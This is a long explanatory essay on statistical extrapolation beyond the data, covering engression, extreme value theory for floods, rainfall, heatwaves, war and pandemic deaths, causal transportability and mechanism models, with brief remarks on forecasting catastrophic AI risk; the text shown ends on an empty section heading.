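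The baker doesn't know which loaves baked hotter than the oven's setting, but he can work it out if he has baked enough of them. Suppose that at a setting of 180, one loaf in ten is at least as dark as the typical loaf at 190. Then the oven must run at least 10 degrees hot one time in ten. So at a setting of 200, the darkest tenth of the loaves baked at 210 degrees or more, and the palest of these shows the effect of 210. This reasoning requires that hotter ovens always produce darker loaves, that the oven's errors are equally common at every setting, and that it runs hot as often as cold.

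Engression assumes Y = g(X + η), where X is the recorded feature, η is random noise and g is a curve that always rises or always falls. Ordinary regression assumes Y = g(X) + η, which would be right if the oven were accurate but the baker's measurements of darkness were not. A very dark reading at 200 degrees would then be a measurement error and contain no information about 210. Shen and Meinshausen prove that under this model, even the full distribution of outcomes doesn't determine g outside the data, unless g belongs to a narrow class such as straight lines.

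When engression's assumptions hold, unlimited data provably determine g up to the highest recorded feature value plus the largest possible noise. If the baker's highest recorded setting is 200 degrees and the oven never runs more than 20 degrees hot, he can learn about temperatures up to 220. A larger maximum noise therefore allows him to extrapolate further. Beyond 220 he again needs a slope limit, but it applies only to the distance past 220.

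If the curve rises, the method can therefore establish typical outcomes only up to the highest outcome that past cases could have produced, although the full version of the model also has a straight-line term, which can extend forecasts further. To learn from the noise what happens at a score of 20, the forecaster would need technologies with recorded scores of 10 or less that behaved as if they had scored 20. Their accident rates would be around 18 per cent if the regression line is right, but no technology on record has a rate above 10 per cent.

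### When the noise assumption is wrong

Shen and Meinshausen analyze the case where the noise is actually added to the curve's output. In their example, the feature takes only two values and the true curve is quadratic. If the curve is x + x² and the recorded feature values are 1 and 2, then with enough data engression settles on the straight line 4x − 2. At x = 10, the line gives 38, while the true curve gives 110.

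The line exactly reproduces both the typical outcomes and their spread at the two recorded values, so checking it against the data would not reveal its errors at other values. Shen and Meinshausen still consider the line a useful fallback, because a quadratic fitted by ordinary regression to two feature values has no unique solution, and its error at other values can be arbitrarily large.

If the baker measures dark loaves less accurately than pale ones, his readings will also vary more at high settings, and engression may treat this as evidence that the curve is getting steeper even if it is not. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extends the method to outcomes that are angles, such as wind direction, and also requires stronger assumptions for extrapolation than for ordinary prediction.

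### How engression performed in tests

Shen and Meinshausen first tested engression on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions. The data came from four curves, with feature values up to 2 and noise that rarely exceeded about 2. Over 20 runs, engression's forecasts of the median agreed almost perfectly up to a feature value of about 4, as the theory predicts, and then drifted from the true curve. Ordinary regression with the same neural networks fitted the data well up to 2, but its forecasts scattered widely beyond that.

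They then used six real data sets, on subjects such as air pollution, births, gene activity and climate simulations. They took pairs of variables and trained the models to predict each from the other, using only the low or only the high values of the predictor. This gave 590 tests, all on targets outside the training range. The table shows how often each method's mean squared error exceeded the lowest in the same test by a given amount.

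| Method | Over 10% worse | Over 30% worse | Over 100% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute errors | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Neural network, squared errors | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression was clearly the most reliable of these methods, but its assumption must have been at least partly false in many of the tests, because it cannot hold fully in both directions for the same pair of variables unless the relation is linear. Shen and Meinshausen take engression's success despite this as evidence of robustness. They also suggest that linear models often came second because the relations outside the training range were close to linear, and such data suit engression's fallback too.

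The targets in these tests came from the same data sets as the training cases and began right at the edge of the training range. A forecaster can conclude that engression is a good choice for extending a well-measured relation, but none of the targets was comparable to a technology built on new principles.

### A simpler relation at the edge

*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) also addresses the ordinary kind of noise. It converts the feature and the outcome to a common scale based on how rare each value is. On the scale used in the paper's illustration, a high value becomes ten times rarer with each increase of about 2.3. The method assumes that, on this scale, the typical outcome follows a nearly straight line at the edge of the data, however complicated the relation is elsewhere.

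Suppose a hydrologist wants to predict a river's height after more rain than she has recorded. She converts rainfall and height to the common scale, fits the nearly linear relation to the wettest days, extends it to the new rainfall and converts the result back into metres. To convert values beyond her records, she uses generalized Pareto tails, a standard model for extremes. Buriticá and Engelke show that the assumption of a nearly linear relation holds for a wide range of relations, with ordinary additive noise and with the noise that engression requires. They report that progression predicted better than random forests in simulations where the targets' features had shifted.

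How far the guarantee extends depends on the tails of the distributions and the amount of data. Under the weakest conditions, the conversion is accurate only for values up to a fixed number of times rarer than the threshold where the tail model begins. If that number is twenty, for example, and one day in ten exceeds the threshold, the hydrologist can use the conversion up to a one-in-200 day. To reach a one-in-2,000 day, she needs a threshold that only one day in a hundred exceeds, and therefore about ten times as many records to have the same number of days above it. Stronger conditions extend the range, and for some distributions there is no limit.

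In the technology example, a score of 20 is 4.8 standard deviations above the average. If scores were normally distributed, about one technology in a million would score that high. Ten cases provide very little evidence about a tail that far out. The theory also covers only outcomes with no upper limit, so the forecaster would have to replace the accident rate with something like the odds of an accident.

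Progression also treats the target as a rare product of the same process that produced the past cases. The hydrologist's assumption fails if the river overflows its banks at a height she has never recorded and spreads across a plain, because extra rain then raises the level much less. A near-straight relation between rainfall and river level on the wettest recorded days is no evidence against this.

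### New combinations of familiar features

Extrapolation can be easier when every feature has a familiar value and only the combination is new. Suppose a driver's commute takes 20 minutes on a clear day, 30 on a snowy day and 25 on a clear night. If the two delays add, the commute will take 35 minutes on a snowy night. But she may drive far more slowly when snow hides the road markings in the dark. She can't use her records to check whether the delays add, because the additive formula has three coefficients and fits the three times exactly.

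*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) presents DExtrI, a method that trains on cases where only one feature is active, such as patients who take one drug, and is designed to predict what happens when several are active. It adds up the separate effects and includes an interaction term such as g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses and g is a curve.

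If both drugs push the sum inside the brackets in the same direction, taking them together moves it further than either does alone. In some single-drug cases, the noise has already moved the sum that far, so the spread of their outcomes contains information about g at those values, just as the baker's darkest loaves contain information about higher temperatures. The total interaction must always rise or always fall as the noise increases. When its assumptions hold, the model determines the outcome for every combination of doses, if each dose is within its own recorded range. It therefore doesn't cover the eleventh technology, whose single score is twice the recorded maximum.

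Šola and colleagues report successful predictions on artificial and real data. They usually include one interaction term and find that adding more rarely helps. But they note that it is hard to tell from the single-feature data how much this choice matters. They recommend checking it on actual combinations, which a forecaster can't do when the target is the first combination of its kind.

Biologists who switch off genes have a similar problem, because they can't test every combination. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that switching off a gene shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, that these shifts add up, and that an unknown function turns the hidden state into the measured gene activity. The paper proves that, under further technical conditions, sufficiently varied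 experiments determine how the hidden shifts affect the measurements. Biologists can then add the shifts to predict the effect of an untested combination.

The proof covers only targets in the span of the past experiments, meaning those that can be produced by adding, subtracting or scaling the recorded changes. Suppose biologists have measured unaltered cells, cells without gene 1 and cells without gene 2. They can predict the measurements for cells that lack both genes, but not for cells without gene 3, because no past experiment changed that gene.

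In the paper's example, switching off gene 3 causes a shift equal to the sum of the shifts for genes 1 and 2. So cells with gene 3 switched off would look exactly like cells with genes 1 and 2 both switched off, whose measurements the model can predict. But nothing in the data links gene 3 to that prediction. The landlord has the same problem when a tenant gets the building's first electric car, even if charging it uses exactly as much electricity as two extra tenants would.

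von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge about which genes are similar, which could bring a new gene within the span. The forecast would then depend on whether that similarity matters for the outcome. On real data from combined gene changes, their method did better than earlier deep learning methods but only about as well as its linear counterpart. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer the more complicated model.

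### How many cases the methods need

Shen and Meinshausen used 50,000 or 100,000 training cases for each curve in their simulations, and their smallest real data set had about 9,000 observations. For quadratic curves, they prove that the error in engression's estimates shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of cases. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases, so someone starting with 36 would need 36,000. The proven limit on the error also rises with distance from the data.

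A few dozen historical technologies are too few to measure the spread of outcomes that engression and DExtrI rely on. If 40 technologies were divided evenly among scores of 1 to 10, there would be four at each score. There would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the four at a score of 10 was in the top tenth of possible outcomes. Engression pools data from all scores, but most of its information about the curve beyond 10 comes from technologies near 10.

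Counting individual uses instead of technologies doesn't solve this. Data from millions of flights can establish the accident rate of aircraft precisely, but aircraft are still only one technology. To learn how accident rates vary among technologies with the same score, the forecaster needs data on more technologies.

The additive-shift method needs fewer kinds of case. If the hidden state has ten dimensions, the method requires at least ten suitably different experiments besides the reference condition, and a few dozen technologies could meet that count. But each experiment must include enough cells to show the whole distribution of measurements, whereas the forecaster has only one accident rate per technology. The features of technologies also rarely change one at a time. Newer technologies may be more powerful, more complex and more widely used all at once, which makes the effects of these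 features hard to separate.

A slope limit can work with very few cases, because the forecaster needs only a starting value and the limit. She can reasonably estimate the accident rate at a score of 10 from ten technologies. But to judge whether one point per unit is still a safe limit at 15, she would need to know something about why accidents happen, because data on more technologies from the same range would not be enough.

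## Estimating catastrophes larger than any on record

For the owner of the riverside pub, unlike the forecaster with the eleventh technology, only the size of the outcome would be new. The highest flood mark on her wall after sixty years is at 1.4 metres, and she wants to know how likely a higher flood is. If she fitted a normal distribution to each year's highest water level, ordinary years would largely determine the curve, and curves that fit those years equally well can give very different probabilities for a two-metre flood. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events, uses only the largest past cases. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, these cases approximately follow one of two related formulas.

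### The two formulas

Engineers often start from block maxima, such as the highest water level in each year. Let M be the largest of many independent observations from one distribution. Suppose that, after shifting and rescaling, the distribution of M approaches a fixed form as the block grows, and that this form is not a single point. It must then be a generalized extreme value distribution,

P(M ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ)},

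where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−e^(−(y − μ)/σ)}, the Gumbel distribution.

Only one family of distributions can describe the maxima of all large blocks, because the distribution has to keep its form when blocks merge. For example, the highest flood of a century is also the highest of its ten decade maxima. Merging T blocks leaves the shape parameter ξ unchanged and multiplies the scale by T^ξ (Belzile and Davison, 2020, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*).

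Annual maxima waste data, because the second-highest flood of a bad year may exceed the highest flood of a quiet one. An analyst can instead choose a threshold u and use every observation X above it. For a high threshold, the excess approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The shape is the same as for block maxima, but σ now depends on the threshold. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet the condition for this result, and compare it to the central limit theorem, which gives averages an approximately normal distribution.

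A low threshold includes ordinary cases that the formula describes badly, while a high one leaves few cases and so increases random error. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). This stability lets an analyst extrapolate from moderately large floods to enormous ones. But the stability is exact only in the limit, and Belzile and Davison warn that extrapolations far beyond the data will inevitably be biased as a result.

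The shape parameter, ξ, matters most. If ξ is negative, outcomes have an upper limit, σ ÷ |ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is zero, the probability of exceeding a given size falls exponentially as the size increases. If ξ is positive, that probability falls more slowly, as a power of the size. The variance is then infinite if ξ is at least 0.5, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is at least 1.

### The thousand-year flood

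Suppose floods rise above 1 metre once in five years on average, and the pub's wall has twelve marks above that height. The yearly rate of floods more than y above the threshold is 1/5 × (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this rate equal to 1/T and solving for y gives the T-year level, which floods exceed once in T years on average:

y = (σ ÷ ξ) × [(T ÷ 5)^ξ − 1],

or σ × ln(T ÷ 5) when ξ = 0. The first three rows of the table use a scale of 1, and the last two use a scale of 15 centimetres.

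| Shape ξ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year level (units above threshold) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hundred-year level | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Thousand-year level | 3.3 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 26.3 |
| Thousand-year flood at the pub | 1.5 m | 1.8 m | 2.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Chance that none of twelve floods passes 1.4 m | 76% | 42% | 22% | 9% |

The ten-year levels are almost the same for all four shapes, but the thousand-year levels differ by a factor of eight. The highest mark, 1.4 metres, is weak evidence about which shape is right. It would be somewhat surprising if the shape were 0.5, but still possible.

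The heights of all twelve floods are not enough to estimate the shape precisely either. In large samples, the standard error of the usual (maximum likelihood) estimate is about (1 + ξ) ÷ √n for n floods above the threshold. With twelve floods, an estimate of 0 would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.57 to 0.57, which includes every shape in the table. To narrow the margin to ±0.2, the owner would need about 96 such floods, or 480 years of marks. In Belzile and Davison's simulations of small samples, with 20 to 50 cases above the threshold, estimates of the shape also tended to be too low, and they warn that going too far into the tail then tends to underestimate the largest events.

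Katz, Parlange and Naveau (2002), in *Statistics of extremes in hydrology*, show the practical effect with a century of daily rainfall from Fort Collins, Colorado, where the gauge recorded 4.63 inches in one day in July 1997. Using only the data up to 1996, they found that such a day had a return period of about 51 years if they estimated the shape and 562 years if they fixed it at zero.

In *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, Coles (2001) concedes that critics can call such extrapolation a "leap of faith", but argues that people have to extrapolate anyway and do better with a method that has some rationale. This is a good argument for an engineer who must choose a height for a sea wall. However, it only supports preferring these formulas to others, and the thousand-year flood at the pub could still be 1.5 or 4.9 metres.

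### Rain in Venezuela

On 14–16 December 1999, the airport at Maiquetía on the Venezuelan coast received 120, 410.4 and 290 millimetres of rain, and the storm killed about 30,000 people in the region. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), the largest earlier event in records from 1961 brought 140 millimetres. Analysts had fitted a Gumbel distribution to the annual maxima, and the standard checks had found no problem with the fit. Belzile and Davison report that a fit to the maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of about 18 million years.

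Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, argued that the storm was much more plausible than that. They used all rainfall above a threshold, treated the season from mid-November to April separately, and accounted for uncertainty about the parameters. They estimated a return period of about 150 years for 410.4 millimetres of rain.

Allowing for uncertainty about the shape parameter raises the estimated probability of extreme events, because the heavy-tailed shapes contribute most of the average probability. For example, a flood 9.4 units above the pub's threshold has a return period of about 60,000 years if the shape is 0 and 1,000 years if it is 0.2. If the two shapes are equally probable, averaging the yearly probabilities gives a return period of about 2,000 years.

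Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, objected that Coles and Pericchi's threshold was too low for the estimated shape to be stable. Using their own checks, they found two suitable higher thresholds but no reason to choose between them. With the threshold at the 97th percentile of daily values, the shape was 0.27 and the return period about 600 years. At the 99th percentile, they were −0.03 and about 30 million years. Neither model fitted the earlier data badly. When they added December 1999 to the data, the return periods fell to 65 and 300 years.

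Coles and Pericchi chose their method knowing what had happened, and they acknowledge that it is easy to be wise after the event. A planner in 1998 could not have told from the fit which threshold to trust, but she could have prepared for the worse of the two answers. She could also have looked beyond the airport's daily series. Belzile and Davison mention a nearby mountain station that recorded 529 millimetres in a day in February 1951. Mountain rainfall is an imperfect guide to rainfall on the coast, but that observation was a reason to take the possibility of a 410-millimetre day seriously.

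Süveges and Davison suspect that the airport's record mixes rain from different atmospheric processes. A frequent, light-tailed kind would account for most rainfall around the 99 per cent threshold, while a rare, heavy-tailed kind would occasionally bring an enormous storm. In a later analysis, described in *Dragon-kings*, they sort the rain into three types and place the 1999 storm in a heavy-tailed type made up of long rainy periods. On this account, most of the large rainfalls in the record provided little information about the 1999 storm.

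### Heat above the fitted limit

A negative shape parameter implies an upper limit, but real events can exceed a limit estimated from past data. In late June 2021, a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The hottest day reached 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

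The team used a generalized extreme value distribution whose location rises with global temperature. When they fitted it to earlier years, its upper limit was below the temperature observed in 2021, so that temperature in effect had a probability of zero under the model. Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a member of the team, says in E&E News' *Heat wave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change* that temperatures "broke way above this upper bound".

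The team then included 2021 in the data and estimated that such heat occurs about once in 1,000 years in the current climate. This estimate assumes that the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones. Philip and colleagues also consider that feedbacks may have amplified the heat and that the event may not have belonged to the "same population", in which case they would not expect their method to work.

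Bercos-Hickey and colleagues favoured this second explanation in a study discussed in *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023). At many weather stations, they found a distribution that fitted the earlier maxima acceptably but fitted poorly once they added 2021. Zhang and colleagues replied with a model that combines data from 438 stations in the United States from 1950 to 2020. When they fitted each station separately, with greenhouse gases as the only explanatory factor, more than 38 per cent of stations exceeded their fitted limits in 2021. Adding drought, urbanisation and an El Niño index reduced this to 28 per cent. Using data from neighbouring stations in each station's estimates reduced it to 10.3 per cent, and allowing for heatwaves that hit many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 per cent.

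This is good evidence that much of the apparent impossibility came from analysing short records one at a time. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the risk in 2020, because Zhang and colleagues designed their model after the event. An earlier version of the model without urbanisation left 9.4 per cent of stations above their limits. The study also omits British Columbia, where the heat was most intense.

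The probability remains very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' model generally gives individual stations a 5 to 30 per cent chance of reaching their 2021 temperatures in a year with the same conditions. Philip and colleagues estimate a 0.1 per cent chance for the regional average. McKinnon and Simpson found return periods of about 100,000 years for similarly unusual temperatures in climate simulations. The three studies define the event differently, so their results need not agree, but a planner would still have to choose among very different levels of risk.

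Physical evidence is also mixed on whether the event was the same kind as earlier heatwaves. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes past heatwaves with similar ingredients, though several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that, unlike in known cases, condensation over the Pacific had warmed the air several days earlier. Forecasters nevertheless predicted the heat several days ahead, using models of the atmosphere instead of a limit fitted to past maxima.

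### Deaths in wars and pandemics

The distribution of war deaths has a heavy tail. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo notes that estimates of the tail's shape parameter are often above 1, which would imply an infinite average number of deaths per war. The true average must be finite, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, convert deaths to a scale with no upper limit, fit the tail of the distribution there, and convert the results back. If a war can kill at most 8 billion people, one with 80 million deaths becomes about 80.4 million on the new scale, one with 4 billion becomes about 5.5 billion, and one that kills everyone becomes infinite. They apply this method to 2,000 years of conflicts and find that the true average is considerably larger than the average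 of the recorded wars.

If one war in a thousand kills a million people and the others kill nobody, the true average is 1,000 deaths per war. But a record of 100 wars has about a 90 per cent chance of including no deadly war, which would make the recorded average zero.

Cirillo and Taleb also dispute the claim that the decades since 1945 show a lasting decline in war. They find no clear trend in the gaps between large wars. If wars above some size start once a century on average, the chance of 75 years without one is 47 per cent, so a long peace is weak evidence about whether the rate has fallen or stayed the same. Fitting one tail to 2,000 years of wars also assumes that the same process produces battles with swords and wars between nuclear powers, and a few decades without a nuclear war cannot confirm that assumption. The data also depend on how historians define a war. *Statistical Consequences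 of Fat Tails* (2020) divides conflicts that lasted more than 25 years into shorter ones, which changes the number and size of the largest cases.

For pandemics, the main dispute is about which heavy-tailed curve to use. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studies about 2,500 years of major outbreaks and concludes that deaths are extremely heavy-tailed, with a potentially existential risk for humanity. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) shows that a log-normal curve, which has a finite mean, fits about as well as a power law with an infinite mean. Both curves pass the usual test of fit (the p-values are 0.95 and 0.21).

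Corral's fitted power-law and log-normal curves differ little within the data but greatly beyond it. Among outbreaks that kill at least 33,000 people, the power law implies that 31 per cent kill at least a million, and the log-normal implies 34.5 per cent. Among those that kill at least a million, the power law implies that 9 per cent kill at least a billion, and the log-normal implies 1.2 per cent.

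Corral also criticises a common test for an infinite mean, which is based on the share of all deaths caused by the single largest event. If the mean is finite, this share approaches zero as more events are recorded, but it does so very slowly for a log-normal curve like the one fitted to epidemics. A large share in the historical record therefore doesn't prove that the mean is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb had already said that their results do not make pandemic risk literally infinite, since the population is limited. Their point answers the objection about the mean, but it doesn't resolve the eightfold disagreement about outbreaks that kill a billion people.

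### A larger event or a new cause

All these applications assume that the next extreme event comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Katz and colleagues quote a condition that Emil Gumbel, a pioneer of the theory, set for floods in 1941: neither the climate nor the river basin may change in an important way during the record or the forecast period. Engelke and colleagues likewise treat extreme targets as draws from the same distribution as the past data.

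Suppose a company builds a dam upstream of the pub. With a shape of 0, the yearly chance of a flood above 1.8 metres was 0.1 per cent. If the dam has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and a failure would submerge the pub, the total yearly chance of such a flood is about 1.1 per cent, or eleven times as high. The marks on the wall are all from floods caused by rain, so they provide no information about the strength of the dam. More marks from before the dam was built would improve the estimate for rain floods, but that estimate would still leave out the larger risk of the dam failing.

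The same error can occur when the cause is already present. If the dam had stood for all sixty years, there would be a 55 per cent chance that it never failed in that time. If it never failed, all twelve floods would still be from rain, and the fitted tail would describe only rain. Reliable extrapolation therefore requires both an unchanging process and a record whose large events include the kind that will produce the catastrophe. The wet spells at Maiquetía rarely included that kind.

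### Disasters caused by a new technology

A forecaster might pool past wars, epidemics, floods and industrial accidents, fit a tail to their death tolls and apply it to a new technology. The result would depend heavily on the mix of disasters. If the probability of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to that toll, one in 10,000 of the disasters that kill at least 100,000 people will kill at least a billion. With the power law that Corral reports for epidemics, the figure is about one in 24. The new technology has no disasters of its own that would show which figure is closer, or whether either is relevant. The tail also describes only how large disasters are once they occur, so the pooled record doesn't show how often the technology would cause one.

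The tail of past disasters is more informative when a technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may spread much as natural ones do, in which case past epidemics are evidence of how many people it might kill. They are poor evidence if its makers designed it to spread differently, and they don't show how often pathogens escape.

Cirillo and Taleb's method cannot estimate the chance that a war causes human extinction. Their converted scale puts a war that kills everyone at infinity, where the fitted distribution has a probability of exactly zero. That zero comes from the choice of scale, not from evidence about wars. The method can still estimate the chance of a war that kills 90 or 99 per cent of humanity.

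Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models a quantity that controls a system's behaviour and fluctuates at random near a threshold beyond which the system changes suddenly and catastrophically. Perrier derives conditions under which the probability of such a change closely matches the tail probability of the resulting damage. This could help someone who knew what the quantity was, how it fluctuated and where the threshold lay, but the paper does not measure either probability for an actual AI system. Perrier acknowledges that empirical data on AI risk are scarce, and that knowing how a system's parameters are distributed does not automatically reveal how catastrophic damage is distributed.

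With a longer record of AI incidents, a forecaster could fit a tail, but Gumbel's condition would be hard to meet when the systems change greatly within a few years. She could let the distribution shift with the systems' capabilities, as Philip and colleagues let theirs shift with global temperature. For systems more capable than any on record, she would need to know how the shift continues beyond the data, and she could not learn that from the incidents.

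## Carrying evidence to new cases through causes

An engineer could estimate the chance that the dam upstream will fail, even though the flood marks on the pub's wall contain no information about it. She could test samples of its concrete, calculate the pressure of the water behind it and find out how often gates of the same make have jammed elsewhere. This is evidence about what makes dams fail, and she can use it even if nobody has built a dam like this one before, but she has to judge which causes work the same way in the new case.

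### Moving a result from one city to another

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when a researcher can compute a causal effect in one population from experiments on another, which the paper calls transportability. In its main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The researchers have no trial in New York, but know the ages of its residents.

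Suppose that the treatment causes a side effect in 10 per cent of people under 60 and 40 per cent of older people. If 80 per cent of people in Los Angeles are under 60, treating everyone there would give a risk of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 16 per cent. If only 30 per cent of New Yorkers are under 60, the risk there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 40, or 31 per cent. The general version of this calculation is the transport formula,

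P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z),

where z is the age group and the asterisk marks the target population. The notation do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment, as opposed to observing who chose to take it.

The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting. Pearl and Bareinboim add a selection diagram for deciding which features to weight by. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then adds a square pointing to every variable whose mechanism or unrecorded causes might differ between the two populations. In this example, a square points to age, and none points to the side effect. By leaving out a square for the side effect, she assumes that a 70-year-old in New York reacts to the treatment like a 70-year-old in Los Angeles, which New York's age statistics can't confirm.

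The same data can require different calculations depending on the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a trial that recorded language skills but not age. Suppose that in Los Angeles everyone over 60 and half of the younger people pass a language test. Then 60 per cent of people pass, and the risk of the side effect is 20 per cent among those who pass and 10 per cent among those who fail. In New York, 90 per cent pass, so weighting by test result gives a risk of 19 per cent.

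That figure is wrong under either of two simple explanations for the higher pass rate. If both cities have the same mix of ages and young New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the risk in New York is 16 per cent, as in Los Angeles. If people of the same age are equally likely to pass in both cities, 80 per cent of New Yorkers must be over 60, and the risk is 34 per cent. The trial results and test scores would be the same under both explanations, so the researchers need to know why more New Yorkers pass.

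An effect is transportable if every causal model that fits the diagram gives the same answer from the available data. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) presents a procedure that finds the right formula whenever one exists. Once researchers agree on a diagram, they can settle whether a result carries over. But they may disagree about the diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is harder than drawing a causal diagram for one of them. If squares point to every variable, the trial in Los Angeles provides no information about New York.

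Pearl and Bareinboim prefer explicit assumptions to the usual lists of things that might go wrong. In their view, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Patients the trial never included

The transport formula requires a risk for every group in the target population. Suppose the researchers want to predict the risk of the side effect in a hospital where half the patients have kidney disease, but the trial excluded people with kidney disease. Of the other half, 30 per cent are under 60 and 70 per cent are older, so their risk is 31 per cent. If the unknown risk for the kidney patients is r per cent, the risk for the whole hospital is 15.5 + 0.5r per cent. Since r could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the overall risk could be anywhere from 15.5 to 65.5 per cent.

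A larger trial in Los Angeles would not narrow this range if it also excluded kidney patients, because the width of the range, 50 percentage points, equals the share of patients in the missing group. If that share were a tenth, the range would be 27.9 to 37.9 per cent. For a single case of a new kind, such as the twelfth technology with its new way of failing, the missing share is 100 per cent and the range is 0 to 100 per cent. The formula can therefore correct for different proportions of familiar kinds of case, but it can't estimate the risk for a missing kind.

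Medical knowledge might narrow the range. Suppose doctors know that the kidneys clear the drug from the blood and that the side effect becomes more likely as the drug builds up. They could then assume that kidney disease never lowers the risk. If the kidney patients have the same mix of ages as the others, their risk is at least 31 per cent, and the range for the hospital becomes 31 to 65.5 per cent. To get a more precise figure, the doctors would need to know how much the drug builds up in kidney patients and how much that raises their risk.

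### Forecasting from component laws

A mechanism model combines separate laws for the parts of a process. For example, a car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver brakes plus the distance it covers while braking. If the driver takes one second to react and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car travelling at v metres per second stops in v + v² ÷ 16 metres. That is about 16 metres at 10 metres per second and 45 metres at 20 metres per second.

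A straight line through those two stops alone would predict about 103 metres at 40 metres per second, while the mechanism model predicts 140 metres. The mechanism model has the advantage that an engineer can check its parts separately. She can measure reaction times in a laboratory and test the brakes at 40 metres per second on a bench, even if nobody has ever driven the car that fast. Each component is then within the range of its own data, although the car's speed is outside the data on whole stops.

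If she can't test the brakes at that speed, she has to extrapolate their performance, and hot brakes may grip less well. Errors can also accumulate when a model has many parts. If a forecast is the product of five quantities and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. Checking the parts doesn't reveal factors the model leaves out, such as ice on the road.

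### The extrapolator's circle

Before relying on a mechanism, a forecaster needs some reason to think it works the same way in the new case. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), using examples from biology and social science. Researchers test chemicals on animals because they can't ethically test them on people. To know that an animal is a good model for people, they seem to need to know how the chemical affects people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the animal test. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

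His answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps of the mechanism in the animal, then compare the animal with people at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA. Enzymes in mice neutralise this substance much more effectively than those in rats, and people are more like rats in this respect. Researchers can therefore choose the rat as the better model without giving anyone aflatoxin.

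Steel also argues that researchers need not compare every step. If any earlier difference that matters would also show up at a later step, such as the amount of damaged DNA, they can compare that later step alone. This makes the method practical when the mechanism is only partly known.

The method works because researchers can examine human livers. For a technology that nobody has built, a forecaster can study designs, prototypes and weaker versions, but she can't check a later step in the finished system. She also has to know where differences are likely, which is hard if the technology is new in ways she doesn't understand.

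### When people change their behaviour

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas warned against using relations estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Many economic relations depend on decisions that people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, people change their decisions, and the relations may change too.

Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), with all rates in per cent. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, a year with 4 per cent inflation has 5 per cent unemployment. A government with accurate data from years when higher inflation was a surprise might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 5 per cent by keeping inflation at 4 per cent. But workers and firms would come to expect 4 per cent inflation and set wages and prices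 accordingly, and unemployment would return to 6 per cent.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. If a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will start selling products that lower cholesterol. These products will be new causes of cholesterol levels in the population, and researchers will have to allow for them when they use cholesterol to predict a treatment's effect on heart disease. In their diagram, a square pointing to cholesterol marks this change in its mechanism.

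Lucas's warning is a reason to model how people decide rather than the overall pattern. A forecaster who knew how people form expectations could predict what would happen under the new policy, but only by assuming that the policy doesn't also change how they form them. For a dangerous technology, even publishing a forecast could change the outcome, since people who expect accidents may take more care.

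### Physics and machine learning in weather forecasting

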